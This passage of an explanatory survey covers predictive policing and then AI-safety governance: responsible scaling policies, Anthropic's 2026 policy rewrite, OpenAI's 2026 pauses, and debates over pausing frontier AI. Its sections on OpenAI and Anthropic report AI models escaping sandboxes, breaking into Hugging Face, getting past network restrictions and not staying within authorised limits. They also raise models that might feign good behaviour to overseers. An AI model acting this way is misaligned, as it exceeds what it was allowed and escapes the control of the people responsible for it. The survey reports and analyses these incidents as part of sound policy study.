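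The other officer used the evidence to reaffirm what police already did. Most offenders and victims in the areas he had in mind were Black or Brown, he said, and police were there "because the data says that's where we need to be." He wanted to acquire the algorithm and thought its open code would help the department look transparent and accountable.

Some interviewees rejected the tool altogether. One, who had been through the criminal legal system and led an organisation for people returning from prison, said the tool could not be neutral and that people who looked like them would suffer because of it. The senior researcher who wanted better patrols also had practical objections. Despite having a PhD, this researcher barely understood how the algorithm reached its conclusions, and thought nobody needed an algorithm to reach them.

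Other researchers and organisers collected data on the police to reveal what officers do. One group obtained misconduct records through freedom of information requests. It also worked with people who had suffered police violence to build a simple program that sorted residents' complaints. The group found similar tactics across the city, which suggested a culture of abuse more than a few bad officers. It did not object to prediction or classification in themselves, but wanted to apply them to the police.

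Many people in community organisations tried to reframe crime as a result of segregation and decades of disinvestment. One compared the criminal legal system to a hospital with only an emergency room. They hoped to repair families and neighbourhoods through measures such as spending on health and income, or clearing criminal records after some years. Several of these proposals are non-reformist reforms in Gorz's sense, since they would reduce the need for police instead of improving the police.

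The evidence showed that arrests responded to crime differently in rich and poor areas, but not whether an additional patrol makes a poor neighbourhood safer, so it did not settle the dispute. Someone who thinks it does will see the pattern as neglect and ask for more police, while someone who thinks patrols mainly do harm will see no reason to equalise them. Rotaru and co-authors had described wealthy areas as getting more than their share of police attention, which sounds like a privilege, but most interviewees used "overpoliced" to describe the burden of policing on poor areas. Interviewees also disagreed about the cause. Training might help if the problem is individual prejudice, but it would do little about segregation. A more accurate algorithm would not resolve either disagreement, although better research on what patrols do to a neighbourhood could narrow the one about whether to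 add more.

Ziosi and Pruss go further and conclude that a response centred on the affected communities would rule out predictive policing. Their interviews support this less firmly than they suggest. They found many participants through referrals, so the numbers cannot be used to estimate how common each view is in Chicago. One community organiser wanted residents to help create the algorithms that others would use on them, which is a demand for a share in control. Another said that many older Black residents ask for more police because "it's the only tool they know", but those residents might disagree with the organiser. Ziosi and Pruss openly oppose such tools and make a reasonable case for listening to the people most affected, but those people do not all want the same thing.

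### How programmes end

A city can stop using predictive policing without resolving any of this. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms in fields from policing to health care. By the time they wrote, 24 of the systems had been abandoned by at least one organisation. The researchers chose cases with enough public documentation to reconstruct what had happened, so these figures don't give a success rate. They identified six phases of abandonment, which may overlap or repeat: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death.

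In February 2017, Pittsburgh began a predictive policing trial with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University without telling the public. Residents could first learn of it in October 2018, when the researchers published a paper. Students at the university filed records requests and learned that nobody had meaningfully consulted the affected communities. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, the students formed a coalition and gathered about 3,600 signatures on a petition. The city replied that the trial had ended, and in September its council voted to ban predictive policing.

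Most of the organisations that gave up an algorithm did so by choice, often after bad publicity. Courts could force the others to stop, but this usually took years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut the care budgets of disabled people, whose lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts. Johnson and colleagues also found that consumer products were abandoned sooner than systems that governments use on people who may not know about them. This makes predictive policing hard to end, since people stopped by the police have little way of knowing that software sent the officers.

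In Los Angeles, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group that opposes police surveillance, wanted abolition from the start. It campaigned against PredPol and a second programme, Operation LASER. Under LASER, officers also gave individuals points for things like gang membership or an arrest with a handgun, and another point for each recent police stop. A higher score made further stops more likely, which created a feedback loop for individuals. The coalition sued for records and in 2018 published a report calling on the police department to dismantle both programmes.

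Under pressure from abolitionists, the Los Angeles police commission asked its inspector general to review LASER and PredPol. His March 2019 report found that officers had been inconsistent in choosing people for LASER, and it could not establish whether PredPol reduced crime. The department ended LASER the following month. It ended PredPol in April 2020, and the police chief said the pandemic had left too little money for it. That explanation does not show that the department accepted the abolitionist argument or would refuse a cheaper product. But the review gave the campaign evidence from the city's own government, much as audits of facial recognition had helped supporters of San Francisco's ban. The review was a reformist method, but it served an abolitionist demand and came about through abolitionist pressure.

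PredPol stayed in business after losing its best-known customer. Johnson and colleagues report that it had contracts with dozens of American cities, many of them previously undisclosed, even as other cities dropped it. The company renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with "Data-Driven Community Policing". In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, acquired some of Geolitica's technology. A campaign against one police department can end its programme, but only a wider law can stop the vendor from selling the same methods elsewhere.

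### The law in the EU and the UK

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned one kind of predictive policing, the use of AI to assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. A tool may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A police force may also be able to escape the ban by combining profiling with other evidence, though such a system will have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, which include testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

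The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places, which is odd because the urn model describes that kind of forecast. The EU has in effect taken the abolitionist position on judging individuals by their profile alone, but it has left the software that started much of the dispute to other laws.

National courts can add their own limits. In 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the state law that authorised police in Hesse to analyse data with HessenDATA, a system built on software from the American company Palantir. The court found that the law let police combine people's data too freely. Hesse then passed a narrower law and kept the system. Johnson and colleagues list the case as one in which a court ended a predictive policing programme, but the outcome was closer to reform.

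The UK has no specific ban on predictive policing, so police may use predictive tools if they comply with general laws on data protection, human rights and equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not doing enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The same duty applies when a force adopts forecasting software. It requires police to look into possible discrimination, but not to give up a tool because residents reject the policing it supports. The government favours the technology, and in August 2025 it announced plans for an AI crime map of England and Wales to help police predict where crime will happen.

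### A tool for abolitionists

People can oppose predictive policing without opposing AI. In *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) set out to design a system with people who practise restorative and transformative justice. These practitioners bring together people who caused harm and people who suffered it, and try to repair the damage without relying on punishment. The researchers interviewed nine practitioners across the United States, then held a session with six, who imagined in small groups how technology could help them mediate a conflict.

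The practitioners mostly wanted help with their own work. They suggested that a language model could draft emails and agendas, prepare educational material, help them reflect after a difficult session and collect the statistics funders ask for. None of the uses the researchers listed involved the model dealing directly with the people in a dispute.

The researchers turned the practitioners' principles into twelve criteria for judging a model's answers. One is whether an answer avoids the language of punishment and shame. Another is whether it recognises when the criminal legal system or another official channel would do more harm, and helps find an alternative. Annotators would compare pairs of answers and rate each against the criteria. Unlike in the audits of facial recognition, the people who will use the tool choose the standards, and they can decide not to use it. The researchers prefer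 the simplest model that works, because the community has little money.

The 2025 paper describes plans to test several commercial models but reports no results, so it does not show that any of them would meet the criteria. Some of the proposed uses also carry a risk familiar to abolitionists from police databases. Practitioners thought AI might transcribe sessions and analyse the tone of what people said. A prosecutor could use a transcript in which someone admits to causing harm, so a group that wants to keep people out of prison would have to decide whether to make one.

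## Responsible scaling policies and why pause advocates reject them

The safety camp's main reformist proposal is the responsible scaling policy, a developer's promise to add safeguards or stop. Supporters describe it as a pause that begins only when a test gives a reason for one. Many people who want an immediate halt to frontier AI think it mostly gives developers permission to continue, since the company that writes the promise also applies it and can change it.

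### How Anthropic's first policy worked

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its first responsible scaling policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy covered only catastrophes that a model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its newest model, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet add much to the risk.

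A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with using search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as an overall success rate of 50 per cent on a list of tasks. A model also counted as ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1 per cent of its training budget would give it either ability. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests did not lower its level, because someone who stole the model could cheaply undo that training.

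Anthropic promised to run its tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to build an equally able model without any improvement in training methods. The company designed the tests to give a warning while a model was still about a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. If the warning comes at 1 unit and the danger begins at 6, a model that just misses the warning at one test will be tested again at slightly under 4 units, before it becomes dangerous. This schedule helps only if the company has put the warning in the right place, and Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet set a firm upper limit on what a model can do.

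Once a test gave a warning, Anthropic had to improve its security before training the model further. The security had to be strong enough that criminals and terrorists would probably fail to steal the model, and even a state would face significant expense in doing so. Before anyone, including Anthropic's own staff, could use the model, leading experts had to spend dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying and failing to get seriously harmful help from it.

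If the security was not ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the warning was a false alarm. If it was, the company would write a better test and update the policy before continuing. If the model really was close to ASL-3, training would not resume until the security measures were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down access to it immediately, and senior staff would consider deleting it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It had not yet defined ASL-4 and compared this way of working to "building the airplane while flying it", but it promised to define the level before training any ASL-3 model.

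Anthropic made all these decisions itself. A designated officer reported every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help govern the company. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust. Outside specialists helped design the tests but could not order a pause.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a December 2023 document, follows similar logic. It covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

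| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | ASL-3: substantially raises the risk of deliberate catastrophe, or shows early signs of self-replication | High: significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. Critical: opens a new route without precedent |
| **Test** | After each fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | Automated tests before deployment, with deeper studies where needed |
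| **Safeguards** | Security before further training, protection against misuse before any use | High: before release, with security during development. Critical: during development as well |
| **Who decides** | The company, with an officer reporting to the board | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
| **If safeguards are not ready** | Pause training | High: do not release. Critical: halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
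| **If a rival is reckless** | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments | May reduce safeguards if this adds no meaningful risk, the company announces it, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's |

### The case for a conditional pause

Holden Karnofsky, who would have preferred a pause, wrote the best-known defence of these policies, *We're Not Ready* (2023). Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 per cent if companies developed advanced AI soon and in much the same way as before. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would stop improving general AI and building the most useful chips for it until people knew how to go further with negligible risk, which might take decades. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial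 interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Karnofsky's case for the policies starts from the fact that most people did not share his views. Some thought the dangers were far-fetched. Others took them seriously but expected researchers to deal with them in time, perhaps with the help of more advanced models. Still others thought the risk was small and cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. None of them would support an immediate halt, but Karnofsky thought they could all agree to stop if a model turned out to be dangerous and the safeguards were not ready. Once they had accepted that a pause might be necessary, they could argue about the conditions. He also worried that a campaign for an immediate halt would produce a weak one, which might apply in only some countries or allow work on better algorithms and chips to continue.

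In "RSPs are pauses done right" (2023), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger argued that people who want a pause presumably have some condition in mind for ending it, so they should campaign for companies to write that condition into their policies. In his view, anyone without such a condition wants a permanent stop, which he did not yet consider realistic.

A responsible scaling policy lets a developer continue until a test gives a warning, whereas the halt that many pause advocates want would last until someone has shown that the next model is safe. This difference matters most when the evidence is poor. Both rules may lead to the same decision if the tests work well, but if a test misses a dangerous ability, only the scaling policy lets training continue. Someone who trusts the tests can therefore regard the policies as a well-designed pause, while someone who doesn't will regard them as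 a way of proceeding without knowing the danger.

### Why pause advocates objected

In "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong" (2023), Siméon Campos, founder of the AI risk organisation SaferAI, criticised these policies. In established risk management, a company first states how much risk it will accept, in terms of the size and probability of harm, and then shows that it stays below that level. Campos objected that Anthropic had instead used capability thresholds too vague for anyone to determine how much risk remained.

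He was right about misuse, since Anthropic gave no figure for a "substantial" increase in risk. His criticism applies less well to self-replication, for which Anthropic set a pass mark and a list of tasks. Readers had a similar argument in the comments under *We're Not Ready*. One complained that Anthropic had not said clearly when it would pause, for how long, or what would allow it to resume. Another called such criticism lazy and quoted the policy's pledge, and a third replied that only one of the quoted passages set a specific condition. Anthropic did say that a pause at ASL-3 would end once the listed security measures were in place. It could not say what would end a pause at ASL-4, because it had not yet defined that level.

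OpenAI's safeguards are open to the same criticism. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the 2025 version's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally did not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

In 2023, Karnofsky reasonably answered complaints about vagueness by saying that good rules for AI would be very hard to write, so companies should make a first attempt that others could learn from. Governments could then build on the result, and he expected their rules to be stricter than anything companies would impose on themselves. This also answers part of the complaint that companies judge themselves, since he never thought the policies would be enough without regulation. Until regulation arrives, however,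 each company decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold in its policy. A commenter on a post by two pause advocates pointed out that Anthropic, which had just accepted a promise of $4 billion from Amazon, would have a strong incentive to say that its model was not yet at ASL-3.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, both of the AI company Conjecture, made a more political objection in that post. They said that many people in the safety camp privately believed that work towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly supported responsible scaling policies. As a result, they argued, politicians and investors concluded that there was an acceptable way to continue, and dismissed those who asked for a halt as a small minority. According to Leahy and Alfour, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used the policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.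 They called this "safety-washing", much as critics in the ethics camp had accused technology companies of ethics-washing, and said that colleagues who stayed silent about their views were lying.

Several readers rejected the accusation of lying. One drew a comparison with the minimum wage, where a person who wants $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. Another suggested that many people at AI companies and grant-makers kept quiet because they did not believe that work should stop. Karnofsky does not fit the accusation, since he said publicly that he would prefer a pause. But Leahy and Alfour's political point does not depend on anyone lying. Even an honest campaign for the second-best policy can weaken support for the best one if outsiders hear only that the experts have found a responsible way forward.

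Karnofsky thought this risk was low. If tougher laws had strong political support, he expected politicians to treat the companies' promises as a minimum. If they had little support, he thought a promise to pause under some conditions would be better than nothing. This assumes that the companies would not withdraw their promises when they became hard to keep.

### Anthropic drops the pledge

The policies did lead to some safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold that requires them. The protections were ready, so Anthropic had no need to pause.

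Anthropic rewrote its responsible scaling policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This change ended its pledge to stop whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic had once described that pledge in *Responsible Capability Scaling* as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses".

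The reasoning behind the new condition is that a company that stops while a close rival keeps going may delay the dangerous technology only slightly, and may hand the lead to someone less careful. But Anthropic had considered competition in 2023 and reached a different conclusion. When it measured the risk from its own models, it refused to count other companies' models as part of the existing danger, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It also allowed itself to loosen the rules in response to a reckless rival only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, whereas in 2026 it allowed itself to do so in response to an ordinary competitor.

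The company replaced the pledge mainly with plans and disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a slightly revised version from April, contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, a procedure for external review and an appendix of commitments about competitors. The external review procedure, which the 2023 policy lacked, answers part of the complaint that companies judge themselves. However, a reviewer who finds a serious danger can no longer cite an unconditional promise to stop.

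The best evidence for the pause advocates' view is that Anthropic's board, which was entitled to change the policy, changed its most demanding part while competition was making that part harder to keep. Pause advocates can argue this without accusing Anthropic of bad faith. A voluntary promise works least well when several companies are closely matched, which is also when they would lose the most by pausing.

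### What OpenAI's framework required in 2026

OpenAI's record is harder to interpret, because the company stopped work several times that year. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research projects where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. The framework did not require this halt. When safeguards fail, it only requires OpenAI to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient.

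OpenAI's next step did follow from its framework. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and continued the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

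It is less clear whether OpenAI did everything the framework required. At the Critical level, the framework requires the company to halt development until it has "specified" adequate safeguards. OpenAI could argue that it did so by setting the new controls, and that work meeting those controls could therefore continue. A stricter reader could reply that the controls were new and that only OpenAI had judged them adequate. The company had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

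On that day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider pause. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating, and said it needed an approach beyond the existing framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, linked the two-week pause to the incident. The framework can account for the restrictions on Astra, but the general pause after a security failure was ad hoc.

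*Path to Astra* also confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this large improvement, an outsider can't tell from the figures whether 91.5 per cent is enough, even together with monitoring and the other protections. AI Lab Watch had identified this problem in 2025.

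On September 20, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to get past its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused again, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported. This response too was largely improvised. No rule prescribed a halt for all the most capable models, though the framework arguably supported one, since it requires adequate safeguards during development for models at the Critical level and a safeguard had just failed.

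The company also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. The decision was in line with the framework, which forbids OpenAI to release a model with High or Critical abilities until its safeguards are sufficient. But OpenAI had also raised its standards since July. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Those standards could be the old framework, the new requirements or both.

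By November some of these emergency measures had become standard practice. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

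OpenAI's pauses, two weeks in the summer and 11 days in the autumn, count against the view that a company under commercial pressure will never stop. But they were far shorter than the minimum of six months that the 2023 open letter had called for. Both also came after models had escaped their restrictions, whereas testing for capability thresholds is meant to let a company act before anything like that happens.

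### The same promise, different decisions

Companies with similar policies can reach different conclusions about whether to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said developers would not have to pause its most capable models if they followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. A responsible scaling policy allows this, since it calls for a pause only when safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, though the company had given them internet access by mistake. Anthropic may have had better safeguards than OpenAI, or a lower standard for calling them adequate, and outsiders had little means of finding out which.

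They also had trouble checking whether OpenAI was following its own rules. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI denied that it had broken the law. In August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI said that the team still existed.

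Both companies later moved towards common rules. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation on the pace of development. Within hours, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the whole industry limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, and that developers show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold. They cited the competitive disadvantage caused by their own September pause and wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

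Altman and Brockman thus accept the pause advocates' point that a company that stops alone is at a competitive disadvantage, though they still want development to continue. A common threshold would remove much of that disadvantage if everyone observed it. They suggest basing it partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories would find it hard to compare their scores and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also come from its internal code, so nobody else can verify them. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits. OpenAI has agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, but such access does not by itself give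 them the power to stop a training run.

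## Proposals to pause or prohibit frontier AI, and the objections

Most people who want to slow or stop frontier AI ask for rules that bind every developer, because a company that stops alone may fall behind its rivals. Some want the rules to bind every country. Supporters disagree about how much development should stop and what would allow it to resume. Others in the safety camp oppose a pause even though they think AI might destroy the world.

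### From a slowdown to a permanent ban

The table lists the main proposals from mildest to strictest. PauseAI and Stop AI are campaign groups, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone.

| | What stops | Who enforces it | What would end it | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordinated slowdown** | Nothing entirely, but developers take longer over each model | Companies at first, then governments | No fixed end | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI |
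| **Pause until conditions are met** | Training of the largest models | Governments that take part | A working regulator, or agreement that the next step is safe | PauseAI |
| **Internationally enforced halt** | Large training runs and dangerous research | A coalition led by the United States and China | Evidence that development can continue without catastrophic risk | MIRI |
| **Permanent ban** | Superintelligence | Governments, by law | Nothing | Stop AI |

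Under a slowdown, developers keep training new models but take more time over safeguards. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a stricter scheme, in which developers stop together when tests find dangerous abilities. It reports a survey in which 93 per cent of 51 experts thought laboratories should pause in that situation.

A conditional pause stops training first. In 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about such pauses among people who all thought AI was dangerous. According to *Pause For Thought*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, they broadly agreed on how a successful pause would work. Governments would ban models above a certain size, such as those that take more computing power to train than GPT-4. They would enforce the ban at home by monitoring high-performance chips, and would refuse to export those chips to countries that did not take part. One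 participant, David Manheim, suggested pausing only until governments had set up an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to check new frontier models.

MIRI's draft treaty would cap the number of calculations used to train a model and would also restrict research. Since the United States and China would not trust each other to comply, the parties would track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. People could keep using today's safe applications.

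The difference between a long halt and a permanent ban may not matter much yet. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, discussed the safety camp's divisions in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025). In response, readers pointed out that PauseAI and Stop AI both want a moratorium now and disagree only about what should follow it. One added that no ban is guaranteed to be permanent, because governments can lift it.

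### Objections to a pause

During a pause, engineers would go on making chips faster and cheaper. When it ended, companies could use all that progress at once, so AI would advance in one jump instead of in steps. If a given budget buys twice as much computing power every two years, then after a four-year pause a company could train a model with four times the computing power of its last one for the same money, without having learned anything from the models in between. This is a strong objection to a pause of fixed length. The debate's organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter had asked for, although many participants had signed the letter.

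The objection is weaker against a halt that also limits chips, or one that governments lift in stages. But the researcher Nora Belrose, who made the debate's fullest case against a pause, doubted that governments could do the latter. She argued that political pressure to end the pause quickly would grow as countries outside the agreement caught up.

Belrose also thought a pause would favour the reckless. The most careful companies and countries are the most likely to obey it, while the least careful researchers could move abroad, or stay at home and secretly use computers in a country without a pause. Some participants in the debate responded by proposing what Alexander calls a surgical pause. The leading country would wait until AI was about to become dangerous, then stop for slightly less time than its lead. If China were two years behind, the United States could stop for just under two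 years and still be ahead. This is sensible in principle, but people may not know when AI is about to become dangerous or how large the lead is.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which studies how advanced AI may develop, thinks the lead is too short in any case. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the other side is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international deal. If that failed and China seemed set on racing, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China. The plan addresses part of Belrose's objection, though the pause would use up some of the lead that the fallback depends on.

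Even people who want a global pause disagree about whether companies and countries should stop unilaterally. In November 2026, Alexander criticised campaigners who urge them to do so and tell safety-minded employees to quit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises his argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. The world would then depend on AI companies taking safety seriously, and he believes a campaign for unilateral stopping makes them less likely to do so. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to.

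Another objection is that safety researchers need powerful models to study. Belrose argued that work done before such models existed had led the field into dead ends, though another participant, Daniel Filan, thought some of it had held up. Amodei made a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are different, and that researchers could greatly reduce the risk with an extra year or two to learn from them. The argument that counted against a pause in 2023 therefore now supports at least a slowdown. Researchers could still study current models during a pause in training larger ones.

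However, more time with these models might not settle whether they are safe. Belrose took it as a good sign that developers had taught chatbots to refuse to say racist things. Others replied that a model could say the right things to people who have power over it while pursuing different goals, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence that it is safe.

Some people expect enforcement of a halt to fail because training methods and chips keep improving, so governments would eventually have to control ordinary laptops. Alexander thinks even a total stop might last only a few decades. Others fear what governments would do to enforce a halt. Belrose thought an effective treaty would require some degree of global tyranny, and she quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who had written that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

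Manheim replied that countries had limited nuclear arms and banned ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning without creating a tyranny. But several countries built nuclear weapons despite the treaties, and he left the debate thinking that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued. Monitoring would also become more intrusive over time. Inspectors can concentrate on huge data centres as long as frontier training needs them, but they would have to watch many more people if a small computer became enough.

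Matthew Barnett, another participant, feared that a temporary pause could drag on indefinitely, as some supposedly temporary moratoriums have. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe or severe decline within a century without AI at more than 50 per cent. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace finds this kind of worry strange. She compares it to someone on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as useful as its supporters say, and that too much regulation would do far less damage than too little.

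Manheim concluded that the two sides differed mostly in their predictions, not their values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, while most who expected it to go badly were open to evidence that a particular system was safe. Alexander's estimate suggests that predictions about a future without AI also matter.

### Tegmark's two sides

Tegmark argues that the safety camp has split into two, which he calls Camp A and Camp B. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, and safely. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it. Members of both signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction, as did Amodei and Altman. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence separated the camps, since Tegmark offered it to the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies and none signed. He says Camp A tends to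 favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines.

Several readers fitted neither camp. One expected Camp B to fail and so thought about how to make Camp A's approach less dangerous, but still helped Camp B wherever it had a chance. Another believed that people could neither stop superintelligence nor control it. A third proposed another group, for people too uncertain to choose, that would make sure both strategies had enough resources. A critic called this group "fake" because hardly anyone who claimed the position acted on it. Tegmark's division seems to conflate what people want with what they think is possible, since a person who would prefer a halt may still spend her career preparing for a race.

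Other readers understood the division but objected to the prohibition itself. One, who appeared to work at OpenAI, supported regulation but said that superintelligence had no agreed definition and that a ban would drive its development into secrecy. Another disliked making public support a condition for lifting the ban, since the public had once opposed seatbelts and the smallpox vaccine. A reader who leaned towards Camp A complained that its opponents had no realistic plan for getting hostile powers to sign a treaty. Tegmark responded to complaints about vagueness by saying that lawyers and experts could work out the details once there was political will for a ban.

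### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki both signed, and their companies endorsed the statement.

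The signatories warned that AI might soon speed up AI research so much that people could not understand or control the results, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause, only for the ability to slow down if necessary.

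Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count in which about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These figures are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. The 1,224 signatories also wanted different things, and cannot all be counted as supporters of a pause. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to coordinate a slowdown to survive, whereas his colleague Dean Ball did not know whether one would ever be necessary.

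Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement progress but thought it much too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapse, officials would close it immediately, and nobody would start by praising the better commutes it might bring. He wanted the signatories to ask for the option to "stop" and considered "pace" a weasel word. Mowshowitz agreed that the risks warranted stronger language, but he defended "pace" because many of the signatories would not have signed a letter that said "stop".

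Some politicians went further than the employees had. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety urged the companies to start coordinating themselves. They thought a coordinated effort to pace development was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's essay and what followed

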